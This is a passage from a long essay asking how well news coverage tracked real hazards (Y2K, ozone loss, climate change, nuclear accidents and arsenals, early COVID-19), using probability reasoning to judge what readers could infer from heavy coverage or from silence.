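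*False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, holds that a properly constructed warning isn't false just because the risk doesn't materialise. If experts warn that ten separate dangers each have a 10 percent chance of happening, and only one happens, all ten warnings were correct.

A warning is harder to judge when people acted on it in time. In the late 1970s American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, because scientists had found that they can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. The regulators instead made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Less than a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Two critics later listed nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". But if a warning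 leads people to remove a danger, the lack of harm afterwards is not evidence that the warning was unfounded.

The best-known dispute of this kind is over the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s the news was full of forecasts of power cuts, grounded aircraft and failing banks. By common estimates, governments and companies spent more than $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

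The quiet New Year by itself is only weak evidence that the Y2K bug was a false alarm, though many people concluded that it was. Suppose a reader thought the bug was equally likely to be a grave danger or trivial, and believed that the repairs had a 90 percent chance of working. A quiet day was then 90 percent likely if the danger was grave and practically certain if it was trivial, so it should have lowered her probability of a grave danger only from 50 to 47 percent.

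Sceptics have a much better argument from the places that prepared least. Italy and Russia did far less than the United States or Britain, and many small firms did nothing, yet they too had few serious failures. If our reader thought that unprepared places had only a 30 percent chance of so few failures if the danger was grave, her confidence that it was grave should have fallen from 50 to 23 percent.

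Programmers who worked on the repairs reply that those places depended less on computers and ran software that its makers had already fixed, which makes their quiet New Year less surprising. If the reader raises the 30 percent to 60, she ends up at 38 percent instead of 23. The programmers can also point to faults that caused trouble. A Michigan grocer sued a supplier in 1997 because its tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, an uncorrected hospital computer got pregnant women's ages wrong in early 2000, and more than 150 received mistaken estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

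These failures show that the bug was real and that important systems needed repair, but the experience of the unprepared countries suggests that civilisation was not about to stop. The press had carried both modest and apocalyptic warnings, so whether the warnings proved true depends, as with DDT, on which ones are meant. Ozone depletion, which governments limited by phasing out the chemicals responsible, is easier to judge because scientists could measure the damage as it happened.

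## How closely did coverage follow ozone depletion and climate change?

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that pushed hairspray and deodorant out of cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

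Scientists have measured ozone since the 1950s, so we can compare the news with the hazard itself instead of with a death toll.

| Period | The ozone layer | What experts believed | American news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | CFCs building up, no measured loss | Serious losses were decades away | Heavy, mostly about spray cans |
| 1979–84 | Antarctic hole opening | Losses would be smaller than feared | Quiet |
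| 1985–90 | Hole deepening | CFCs were to blame | Heavy |
| 1990s | Losses at their worst | The cause was settled | Much lighter |
| Since 2000 | Slow recovery | Full recovery would take decades | Light |

### The spray-can years

The first burst of coverage is unusual because latent risks seldom get much attention. Time ran an article called "Death to Ozone" within four months of the chemists' paper, although nobody had fallen ill or detected any loss of ozone. Business Week published "Why aerosols are under attack" in 1975 and Newsweek published "Saving the Ozone" in 1976, according to a reading list in Columbia University's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism*. The story involved aerosol cans, which readers kept in their bathrooms, and a fight between scientists and manufacturers.

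The US government banned CFCs in most spray cans from October 1978, and the controversy died down. But factories kept making CFCs for refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and the gases already in the air would last for decades. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences more than doubled its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 7 percent to about 16 percent, but news coverage did not return to its earlier level.

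### What could a reader in 1982 have inferred?

If a reader in 1982 hadn't seen a story about ozone for a long time, that gave her no reason to think the spray-can ban had solved the problem. A newspaper that had lost interest after the ban would have run just as few stories if CFCs were still accumulating.

She might also have guessed that scientists had become less worried, which was partly true. The Academy cut its forecast to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984.

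She had better grounds than the house buyer in Pennsylvania for taking the lack of news as a sign that nothing was wrong. Hardly anybody was measuring radon in houses, but ground stations around the world were measuring ozone, and a NASA satellite had been mapping it since 1978. She could reasonably have thought that somebody would have noticed if much of the ozone layer had disappeared.

But Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual loss of ozone, which would at first be hard to tell apart from natural variation. Even if they were right, there would be little to report in 1982. Suppose the reader thought there was a 50 percent chance that CFCs would eventually do serious damage. Suppose she also thought the news had a 90 percent chance of being quiet in 1982 if the damage was coming and a 98 percent chance if it wasn't. The quiet should then have lowered her estimate only to 48 percent.

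A large amount of ozone was already disappearing over Antarctica every spring. In the early 1980s, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey saw unusually low ozone readings from their station at Halley, but they suspected the instrument was faulty and checked it against another before publishing. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, and its software flagged them as probable errors.

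So she could properly have inferred only that no one had announced a large loss. A better-informed reader who looked up the Academy's reports would have been further from the truth. That reader would have sensibly followed the experts towards a smaller estimate, but the experts' models left out the chemical reactions on icy polar clouds that were destroying the Antarctic ozone. Like Victoria during the newspaper outage, this reader would have held a justified but false belief.

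### From the hole to the treaty

In May 1985, Farman's group published its finding that spring ozone over Halley had fallen by more than a third. The earliest New York Times article about it on the Columbia list, "Low Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica", appeared almost six months later, on 7 November. A newspaper reader who took the lack of coverage that summer as evidence that nothing had been found would have been wrong.

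Coverage then grew quickly. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, and they later strengthened it to phase out CFCs.

In *Sounding the Global Alarm*, Mazur and Lee (1993) credit the New York Times, a few other big news organisations and their sources with making the global environment a national concern in the United States in the late 1980s, but they don't think anyone planned it. Several environmental problems with different groups of supporters happened to become major stories at about the same time, and each story drew attention to the others. Editors were interested in ozone partly because they were interested in the climate and rainforests, so a reader who saw more articles about all three did not have three independent signs of danger.

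In a later article, *Global Environmental Change in the News* (1998), Mazur found that the American media covered ozone depletion, climate change, rainforest destruction and species extinction prominently from 1987 to 1990, but that coverage then fell. Experts had known about all four hazards for years before the press took them up.

Ozone depletion was still getting worse when coverage fell. According to *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, losses in the 1990s peaked at 70 percent over Antarctica in spring and 30 percent over the Arctic, while the year-round global loss was 3 percent.

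The treaty had made future ozone damage much less likely, which could justify less coverage even if the damage already under way was growing. But this progress probably wasn't why editors lost interest, because coverage of all four subjects in Mazur's comparison fell in the same years, and no comparable treaty was dealing with the climate or the rainforests.

Ozone made headlines again in early 1992, when NASA warned that a hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. In *The Hole Story*, a hostile account in Reason, a NASA scientist admits that the agency "really jumped the gun". By late February the level of ozone-destroying chlorine monoxide had dropped sharply, and no hole formed over the United States. The magazine suggests that NASA wanted to help its budget request, but its main evidence is the timing. The warning was a false alarm about one winter, but the wider danger was real in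 that decade and was getting less attention than it had in 1989.

### A small hole, then a large one

Ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have declined since. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026.

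Anyone who followed the yearly stories about the ozone hole would have been confused lately. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, and WMO (2026) put its maximum ozone deficit more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

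Each year's ozone hole is something like a hazard event. Its size makes a good headline, but it depends heavily on the weather and is weak evidence of whether the risk is rising or falling.

The delay in the ozone layer's recovery is less newsworthy but matters more. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the date when stratospheric chlorine is expected to return to its pre-1980 level moved from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 report. Part of the delay comes from changes in the models, and part from real emissions. Factories may still legally make ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other chemicals, and more leaks out than scientists had assumed. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) puts the leakage at typically 3.6 percent of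 production, compared with 0.5 percent in the reference case. If leakage continues at that rate, recovery outside the polar regions could come about seven years later. Because this delay would not happen on any particular day, newspapers have no obvious occasion to report it.

### Why ozone was easier to picture

Ozone depletion caught the public's attention more easily than climate change, although climate change is the larger problem and both involve invisible gases. Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, attributes this to what he calls bridging metaphors, which connect a scientific idea to something people already understand from popular culture. People can picture a shield with a hole that lets in dangerous rays without knowing any chemistry. Ozone loss also produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk with everyday relevance. People could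 think about it whenever they put on sunscreen. Climate change had neither advantage, and Ungar concluded that it remained "in a public limbo".

If he is right, part of the difference in attention had nothing to do with how dangerous the two problems were, because a small risk is about as likely as a large one to have a good metaphor.

His explanation accounts better for what people understood than for how much the press wrote. The metaphor of the hole was as vivid in 1995 as in 1989, but coverage had fallen. In the two decades after his article, climate change became one of the most discussed subjects in the world without acquiring a metaphor as good as the hole.

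### The quiet before 1988

The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958, and the annual average has risen every year. This is an unusually clean record to compare with the news. The table shows the annual average in parts per million (ppm).

| Year | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | What experts believed | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 316 | Burning fuel might warm the planet | Occasional |
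| 1981 | 340 | Doubling carbon dioxide would bring 1.5 to 4.5°C | Sparse |
| 1988 | 352 | Some said warming had begun | Sudden jump |
| 1994 | 359 | The evidence was growing | Low |
| 2009 | 388 | Humans were very likely the main cause | Peak around the Copenhagen summit |
| 2021 | 416 | Human influence was unequivocal | Highest year since at least 2004 |
| 2025 | about 427 | No change | Well below 2021 |

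By the early 1980s the scientific case for climate change was already strong. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) online history of climate science, the world was hotter in 1980, 1981 and 1983 than in any earlier year with good records. An authoritative panel reviewed the gloomy predictions about greenhouse gases and found nothing wrong with them. The New York Times reported this, but deep inside the paper.

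*Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*, from the National Association of Science Writers, cites polls showing that only 38 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1981 and 40 percent in 1987.

A reader in 1985 who thought "if the climate were really in danger, I would have heard" would have been making a worse mistake than someone who reasoned the same way about ozone in 1982. Scientists had not yet found the Antarctic hole in 1982, but by 1985 they had been publishing warnings about the climate for years. In terms of the earlier model, d was high and r was low. The reader could also have raised x by reading science magazines and journals at a library. In Trumbo's counts, the three big television networks' evening programmes ran a total of 81 stories on global warming, while New Scientist, Nature, Science News and Science ran 534.

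In the summer of 1988, drought spread across the United States, and on a very hot day in June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent sure that the warming was not a natural fluctuation. Coverage jumped, and within a few years 86 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect.

The amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 0.7 percent in 1988, so the hazard can't explain the jump in coverage. Hansen's testimony was real evidence, since a senior scientist would be less likely to give it if the planet weren't warming. The drought was much weaker evidence, because the United States had suffered droughts long before, but it probably did more to put the testimony on front pages. A reader who learned that a hot summer had prompted the stories should have given the number of stories little weight and paid attention to what Hansen said.

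Public concern rose from 1987 to 1989 and had faded by 1993. Mazur points out that warming intensified during the quiet years from 1992 to 1996, and that an ostensibly sympathetic administration was in the White House for most of that time.

### Summits, films and leaks

Since 2004, the University of Colorado's Media and Climate Change Observatory has counted stories that mention climate change or global warming. It now tracks 127 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 58 countries (Aoyagi, Appelgren et al., 2026).

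Most of the peaks have an obvious cause. Coverage climbed in 2006 and 2007, the years of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a major report from the UN's climate panel. It rose again in late 2009, when world leaders met in Copenhagen, and in 2021, when they met in Glasgow.

A few weeks before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data. Later inquiries found no fraud. The articles about the emails added to climate coverage, but many of them gave readers reasons to think the danger was exaggerated. Anyone who treated the number of stories as a measure of danger would have counted even these articles as evidence of greater danger.

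Coverage has fallen since 2021 while carbon dioxide has risen. According to *Climate Coverage Falls As Risks Rise* (2026), coverage in 2025 was 38 percent below its 2021 peak and ranked tenth among the 22 years tracked by the Media and Climate Change Observatory. It fell by 14 percent in 2025 alone. That was the third-warmest year on record. It included devastating fires in Los Angeles and a heatwave that killed more than 24,000 people in Europe, according to the University of Colorado's SPIKE Center for Sustainability Education (2026). The Observatory's *It reads like satire* (2026) reports that coverage in the first half of 2026 was almost 32 percent lower than in the first half of 2025, although it had begun to recover by June.

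*The worrying question about climate journalism right now* asks whether the Observatory's figures fell because journalists lost interest or because of how stories are counted, but doesn't settle the question. The Observatory counts climate stories rather than measuring their share of all news. If a newspaper lays off staff and prints 20 percent fewer articles of every kind, its climate count will fall by 20 percent even if its editors care as much as ever. Nieman Reports' *What Is Happening to Climate Journalism?* (2026) describes a wave of such layoffs.

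Television helps to show whether coverage fell because of layoffs or because editors chose other subjects, since a half-hour programme stays the same length when a network cuts reporters. Covering Climate Now's *Announcing ‘A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority’* reports that ABC, CBS and NBC cut their climate airtime by 35 percent in 2025. In France, Torrente (2026), in *COP31 : jamais la radio et la télévision n’ont aussi peu parlé d’environnement*, compared broadcasts during the UN's yearly climate summits and found that environmental coverage fell by 38 percent between the 2023 and 2026 summits. Layoffs may exaggerate the fall in the Observatory's counts, but editors do seem to have shifted to other subjects.

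The public had not obviously asked for less climate coverage. Lee (2026), in *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest*, argues that reader interest rose, and Puel (2026), in *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs*, finds that public worry grew as coverage shrank.

Carbon dioxide is an imperfect measure of risk because the risk depends on future warming. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen somewhat since the early 2010s as clean energy became cheap, so falling coverage could in principle reflect a falling risk. But those forecasts changed gradually, with nothing like the rise in coverage up to 2021 or its drop of nearly a third from one year to the next.

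### False balance

For many years, American newspapers also misled readers about what scientists thought. In a 2004 paper, Max Boykoff, who now leads the Observatory, and his brother Jules examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although scientists were far from evenly divided. Journalists were following a professional rule to quote both sides, and the result is now called false balance.

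A reporter who always quotes one scientist from each side will write the same balanced article whether scientists are split fifty-fifty or ninety-nine to one. The balance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of how scientists are divided. A reader who knew that reporters followed this rule could have discounted the balance.

In *Good press, bad press*, Howland (2006) compared the arguments in more than 1,000 articles about ozone and climate, published over 25 years by two news agencies and the New York Times. The arguments about ozone developed as the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Uncertainty remained prominent in the climate coverage, which Howland blames on skilful industry lobbying, scientists who couldn't or wouldn't put their work in context, and reporters' attempts at balance. At the time of writing, he saw very recent signs of change.

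Newspapers, at least, did move away from false balance. Lucy McAllister and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 articles from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that about 90 percent accurately represented the human contribution to warming, though some conservative papers did noticeably worse. Most newspaper reporting on the causes of warming today is therefore not falsely balanced, but a reader who formed her opinion in 1995 and hasn't followed the subject since may still be influenced by the older coverage.

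### Existence, size and growth

Heavy coverage did inform people that there was a problem. The press was right to take ozone seriously in 1974 and the climate in 1988, and the doubling in the number of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect suggests that many learned of it this way. But these two cases are famous partly because the hazards turned out to be real, so they don't show that a burst of coverage is always right. Mazur's 31 warnings, of which 13 were false alarms, are a fairer sample. Light coverage didn't mean that there was no problem either, since both hazards were well under way before coverage became heavy.

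The amount of coverage was almost useless for judging how large either problem was. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, and the UN's climate panel gave the same central estimate in 2021. Climate coverage rose and fell repeatedly between those years.

Coverage was an even worse guide to whether the problems were growing. Ozone coverage dropped off around 1980 as the hole opened, and again in the 1990s when the losses were at their worst. It is also low now, while the layer is recovering. Carbon dioxide has never fallen in the climate record, so we can't tell how coverage would respond if it did. But each decline in climate coverage, after 1990, 2009 and 2021, came while the concentration was still rising. A reader can learn more about the trend by checking the free Mauna Loa figure once a year than by counting headlines every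 day.

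## How closely did coverage follow nuclear dangers?

We can't measure the chance of a reactor meltdown or a nuclear war directly, as we can measure carbon dioxide in the air. For nuclear power, we can compare coverage with deaths from accidents. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so for weapons we can compare coverage with the size of the arsenals and with the occasions when a nuclear war nearly started.

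### Three reactor accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island lost its cooling water and about half of its core melted, though the building around it contained most of the radioactivity. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned for days. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

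| Accident | Early deaths from the blast or radiation | Estimated later cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0 | None to about 1 |
| Chernobyl | About 30 | 4,000 to 60,000 |
| Fukushima | 0 | Too few to detect, or up to about 1,300 |

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll differ so much mainly because hundreds of millions of people received tiny doses. Multiplying a very small risk by that many people gives thousands of deaths, but nobody knows whether doses that small kill anyone. At Fukushima the evacuation did more harm than the radiation, and local authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths, mostly of old people, to the upheaval it caused.

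Three Mile Island killed few people or none, yet more than 300 out-of-town reporters had arrived by the fourth day, and The New York Times put four stories about it on one front page. Reason's *Nuclear News Meltdown* (2011) reports 1,936 stories about Fukushima in American daily newspapers by 28 March, 17 days after the tsunami. Raw counts from different decades are hard to compare because, as Friedman points out in *Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* (2011), the internet carried far more information about Fukushima than the media had provided about the earlier accidents. But all three accidents were enormous stories, and a reader could not have guessed from the first week's headlines that one would kill thousands of times as many people as another.

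The mismatch between coverage and danger is much larger when nuclear power is compared with competing fossil fuels. Estimates of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution range from about one million to more than eight million a year worldwide. At those rates, this pollution killed roughly 50,000 to 400,000 people in the 17 days that produced those 1,936 stories.

Critics disagree about whether the coverage of these accidents was too alarming. Reason cites a 1987 comparison of Chernobyl coverage with scientific opinion on nuclear power, and calls the gap between them huge. The sociologist Celine-Marie Pascale makes the opposite complaint about Fukushima. According to Daily Kos' *News coverage of Fukushima disaster minimized health risks to general population*, she analysed more than 2,000 articles from four American outlets and found that only 6 percent focused on health risks to the public.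 Those articles usually described the risk as low, which fits most later estimates. A reader could have seen hundreds of articles about Fukushima and learned very little about whether the radiation would hurt anyone. After Three Mile Island, a government task force called the coverage of radiation "abysmally inadequate", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

### The chance of something worse

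Defenders of heavy accident coverage can reply that deaths are the wrong measure, because an accident that kills nobody may still show that a much worse one is possible, and nobody knows how an accident will end while it is going on. Physics Today's *Science and the media* quotes an editorial from March 2011 complaining that American coverage dwelt on the reactors although the earthquake and tsunami had done far more damage. The editorial was right about the damage, since the tsunami killed more than 18,000 people, but the tsunami was over and the reactors were still out of control. That month a Japanese official drew up a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. The government kept it secret until the following year.

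An accident at one reactor can also be evidence about the others. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by 1979, so if the study was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2 percent. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance was about 18 percent. The meltdown at Three Mile Island therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favour of the higher rate.

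This is a good reason to take the accident seriously, but the number of stories is still a poor guide to which source of energy is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a reactor accident that kills 100,000 people, which is more than almost anyone attributes to Chernobyl. That comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Even on the lowest estimate, air pollution from fossil fuels kills 1,000 times as many people, while fossil fuels supply only about twenty times as much energy as nuclear power.

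### Attention to nuclear war

American attention to nuclear weapons has risen and fallen. According to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the number of magazine articles about them surged in 1954 and fell steeply after 1963. Attention rose again in the early 1980s, when NATO planned to put new American missiles in Europe. *Nuke Pop* (2016) counts 7 to 35 works of fiction about nuclear war a year from 1946 to 1979, and 30 to 85 a year in the 1980s.

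| Year | Warheads in the world (rough estimates) | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 13,000 | 64% of Americans called war the most urgent problem |
| 1965 | 38,000 | 16% did |
| 1975 | 47,000 | War had dropped off the list |
| 1986 | 65,000 to 70,000 | High, though past its peak |
| 2022 | 12,700 | Web searches for "nuclear war" soared when Russia invaded Ukraine |

The poll figures come from Boyer and the search data from Orlando (2022), *Nuclear Anxiety is Nothing New. Here’s How to Handle It*. Between 1959 and 1975 the number of warheads more than tripled while the subject almost disappeared from public discussion.

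In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and by 1959 fallout was turning up in American wheat and milk. The test ban treaty of 1963 moved the superpowers' tests underground and out of sight, which left editors with little to report. Boyer also blames the decline in attention on soothing publicity for nuclear power and the strategists' impenetrable jargon. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* recounts how the Vietnam War then took up the attention of people who might have campaigned about the bomb.

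Caldara and Iacoviello (2022), in *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, searched three American newspapers back to 1900 for articles about wars and threats of war. One of their searches looked for articles that contained both a phrase such as "nuclear war" or "hydrogen bomb" and a word such as "danger" or "tension". Matches, as a share of all articles, peaked in August 1963, when governments were signing the test ban, rather than in October 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers closer to nuclear war than ever before. Good news about a danger can evidently produce as many stories about it as the danger itself. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that surveys on the subject also peaked after events such as the test ban and later arms talks.

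Newspapers did cover the missile crisis. Caldara and Iacoviello's broader measure of threats, which also includes words such as "blockade", had its third-largest monthly jump since 1900 in October 1962. But they add that the crisis was far more dangerous than people understood at the time. The US government didn't know, for example, that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons.

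Their combined measure also correlates closely with worldwide deaths in war (0.82). The correlation for threats alone is only 0.46, so newspapers were a better guide to current wars than to possible future ones. Caldara and Iacoviello's *Online Appendix* (2021) reports a good match between the number of nuclear tests and coverage of them, as we would expect if coverage follows events.

Coverage may also have followed the arms race more closely than the warhead totals suggest. Gresham (2015), in *The Missile Gap*, found that plutonium production had more influence on coverage than presidents' rhetoric did, although he had set out to show that American leaders whipped up a panic about Soviet weapons between 1955 and 1990. American plutonium production was high around 1960, fell from 1964 and rose again in the 1980s, much like the waves of attention. But a country that makes less plutonium still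 has the bombs it made before, so a reader who relied on the news would have had some idea of how fast the superpowers were arming but little idea of how many weapons they had.

### Were the quiet decades safer?

Nuclear risk depends on how likely anyone is to use the weapons, as well as on how many there are. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved after 1963, so Boyer allows that the decline in fear "had a certain rational basis". He still thinks most of the calm was unjustified. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the 1963 test ban treaty than in the five years before it, and both countries kept developing more destructive weapons. If better relations halved the yearly chance of war while bigger arsenals doubled the number of people a war would kill, the expected number of deaths per year stayed the same.

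Near-misses also happened in the quiet years. In May 1967 a solar storm blinded the American radars that watched for Soviet missiles. Commanders at first suspected deliberate jamming, which they would have regarded as an act of war, and had begun to prepare aircraft when forecasters identified the cause. The episode became widely known only in 2016. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the United States put its nuclear forces on a higher alert.

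The lack of a nuclear war doesn't settle the question either. If the chance of war was 1 percent a year, the probability of having none in the sixteen years from 1964 to 1979 was 85 percent. If the chance was 0.1 percent a year, the probability was 98 percent, so the lack of a war is only weak evidence that the risk was the lower one.

The political scientist John Mueller would say that the press erred in the years when it covered nuclear dangers heavily. His *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2018) argues that both critics and supporters of these weapons have vastly exaggerated their importance, and that they were not even necessary to prevent a third world war. But even if the superpowers had little wish to fight, a false alarm could still have led them into war.

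The decades with little nuclear coverage were very probably safer than the two weeks of the Cuban missile crisis. It is much less clear that they were safer than the late 1950s, when people worried more and the arsenals were far smaller. A reader in 1975 should have inferred almost nothing about the danger from the lack of stories.

### Kyshtym and the false missile alert

In September 1957 the cooling failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste at a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the tank exploded. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the plant's own town didn't appear on maps. The explosion contaminated an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved more than 10,000 of them away, often without telling them why. When people noticed a strange glow in the sky, a regional newspaper said it was the northern lights.

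The CIA learned of the accident within a few years and didn't publicise it either, perhaps because the news might have turned Americans against their own nuclear plants. So anyone who assumed that the United States would reveal an explosion at a Soviet plant because the two countries were rivals would have been wrong in this case.

The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the accident in a British magazine in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story rubbish. Medvedev then went through Soviet ecology journals and found studies of lakes, plants and animals contaminated with radioactive strontium and caesium. The studies didn't say where the contamination was or how it got there, but he worked out from the species that it was in the Urals. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

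The false missile alert happened on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alert. The public heard nothing about the alert until the 1990s.

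American news covered nuclear war heavily that autumn, and in November about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about it. Someone who inferred from this that the danger was high would have been right, although the false alert had contributed nothing to the coverage. Many people seem to have concluded the opposite. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling by the time the film appeared.

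### How Flyorov read the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist and Soviet air force lieutenant, wrote to Stalin that he had noticed research on fission disappearing from Western journals. Fission is the splitting of atomic nuclei, which releases the energy in a bomb. Flyorov had no direct evidence of a secret weapons programme, but he knew several things that made the absence of published research informative.

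Flyorov knew how much fission research the journals should have been publishing. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone. In February 1941, the Soviet physicist Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, still cited numerous recent papers, most of them from abroad, as grounds for thinking a chain reaction was possible. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, which should have brought replies from abroad. Yet their paper "passed without comment", as JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, puts it. Flyorov could also check the journals himself instead of relying on someone else's account of them.

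He also had to consider innocent explanations, such as Western physicists having dropped fission to work on radar. Suppose he initially put the probability of a secret programme at 10 percent, and thought the papers would almost certainly disappear if there was one, but had a 20 percent chance of disappearing even if there wasn't. Their disappearance should then have raised his probability to about 35 percent. But the journals were still arriving and printing other physics, and the leading fission researchers had all stopped publishing on the subject. If this cut the chance of the papers disappearing without a programme to 5 percent, his probability should have risen to about 68 percent.

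He was right. American physicists had been withholding their fission papers since 1940. In Britain, the physicist Patrick Blackett sent four such papers to the Royal Society that November, saying that secrecy had prevented their publication and that he had forgotten about them for some months, according to The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007).

The effect of Flyorov's letter is easy to exaggerate. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British and American work since 1941, and Stalin started a small programme around the end of 1942 after both scientists and spies prodded him (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb Geographies*). Flyorov also couldn't have learned from the silence how far the Americans had got.

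### What secrecy does to the argument from silence

Radon stayed out of the news because hardly anyone had detected it in houses. Thousands of people knew that something had happened at Kyshtym, so a reader who asked only whether anyone would have noticed an accident would have been falsely reassured by the lack of coverage. She also needed to ask whether the people who noticed were free to say so. If a Soviet newspaper reader had a 2 percent chance of hearing about a real accident, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that one had happened, seeing no coverage should have lowered her estimate only to 9.8 percent.

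That reader also could not have treated silence as evidence the way Flyorov did. Flyorov noticed that a steady stream of scientific papers had stopped, but Soviet newspapers had never reported accidents at plutonium plants, so their silence in October 1957 was the same as in any other month.

Secrecy also makes alarming news reports less reliable. The Soviet government said nothing about Chernobyl for two days, until a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off the radiation alarms. Even then it issued only a few sentences. With so little information available, an American news agency reported that 2,000 people had died, when only two had. The Swedish measurements were much better evidence than the silence or the rumour, because they came from people the Soviet government couldn't control.

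## What could a newspaper reader have inferred about pandemics?

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Eleven weeks later, much of Europe and North America was shutting down. *Coronavirus Coverage*, Stover's March 2020 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a "two-month barrage" of coverage that left many Americans unconcerned. Yet many people felt that nobody had warned them, and some blamed the press for having been too busy with President Trump's impeachment trial.

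Three studies that counted news stories help answer this question. *Pandemic Pulse* (Krieg, Schnur and colleagues, 2020) used GDELT, a database that monitors news in over 100 languages. *The shape of the coronavirus news story* (Head, Braun and colleagues) counted 125,696 stories from 66 American outlets. *Examination of Mainstream News Network Coverage of the Novel Coronavirus* (Peacock, Mittenthal and colleagues) searched the websites of five American television networks. The table shows their results alongside the numbers of known cases and officials' statements at the time.

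| 2020 | Known cases by the end of the period | Officials | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 January | About 200, nearly all in Wuhan | Wuhan: no clear signs of spread between people | A trickle: 131 stories in the 66 US outlets on 15 January |
| 20–31 January | About 10,000, with 2 in the UK | Trump: "totally under control"; the World Health Organization (WHO) declares an emergency | Sudden rise; 18,636 articles worldwide on 31 January |
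| 1–12 February | About 45,000, with 13 in the US | US: immediate risk to the public is low | Slow decline worldwide |
| 13–23 February | About 79,000 | WHO: the chance to contain the virus is narrowing | Slow decline worldwide |
| 24 February–10 March | About 115,000, with about 1,000 in the US | US health officials: a question of when, not if | Second sudden rise |
| 11–18 March | About 200,000 | WHO: this is a pandemic | Peak of 123,623 articles worldwide on 18 March |

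### Did impeachment crowd out the virus?

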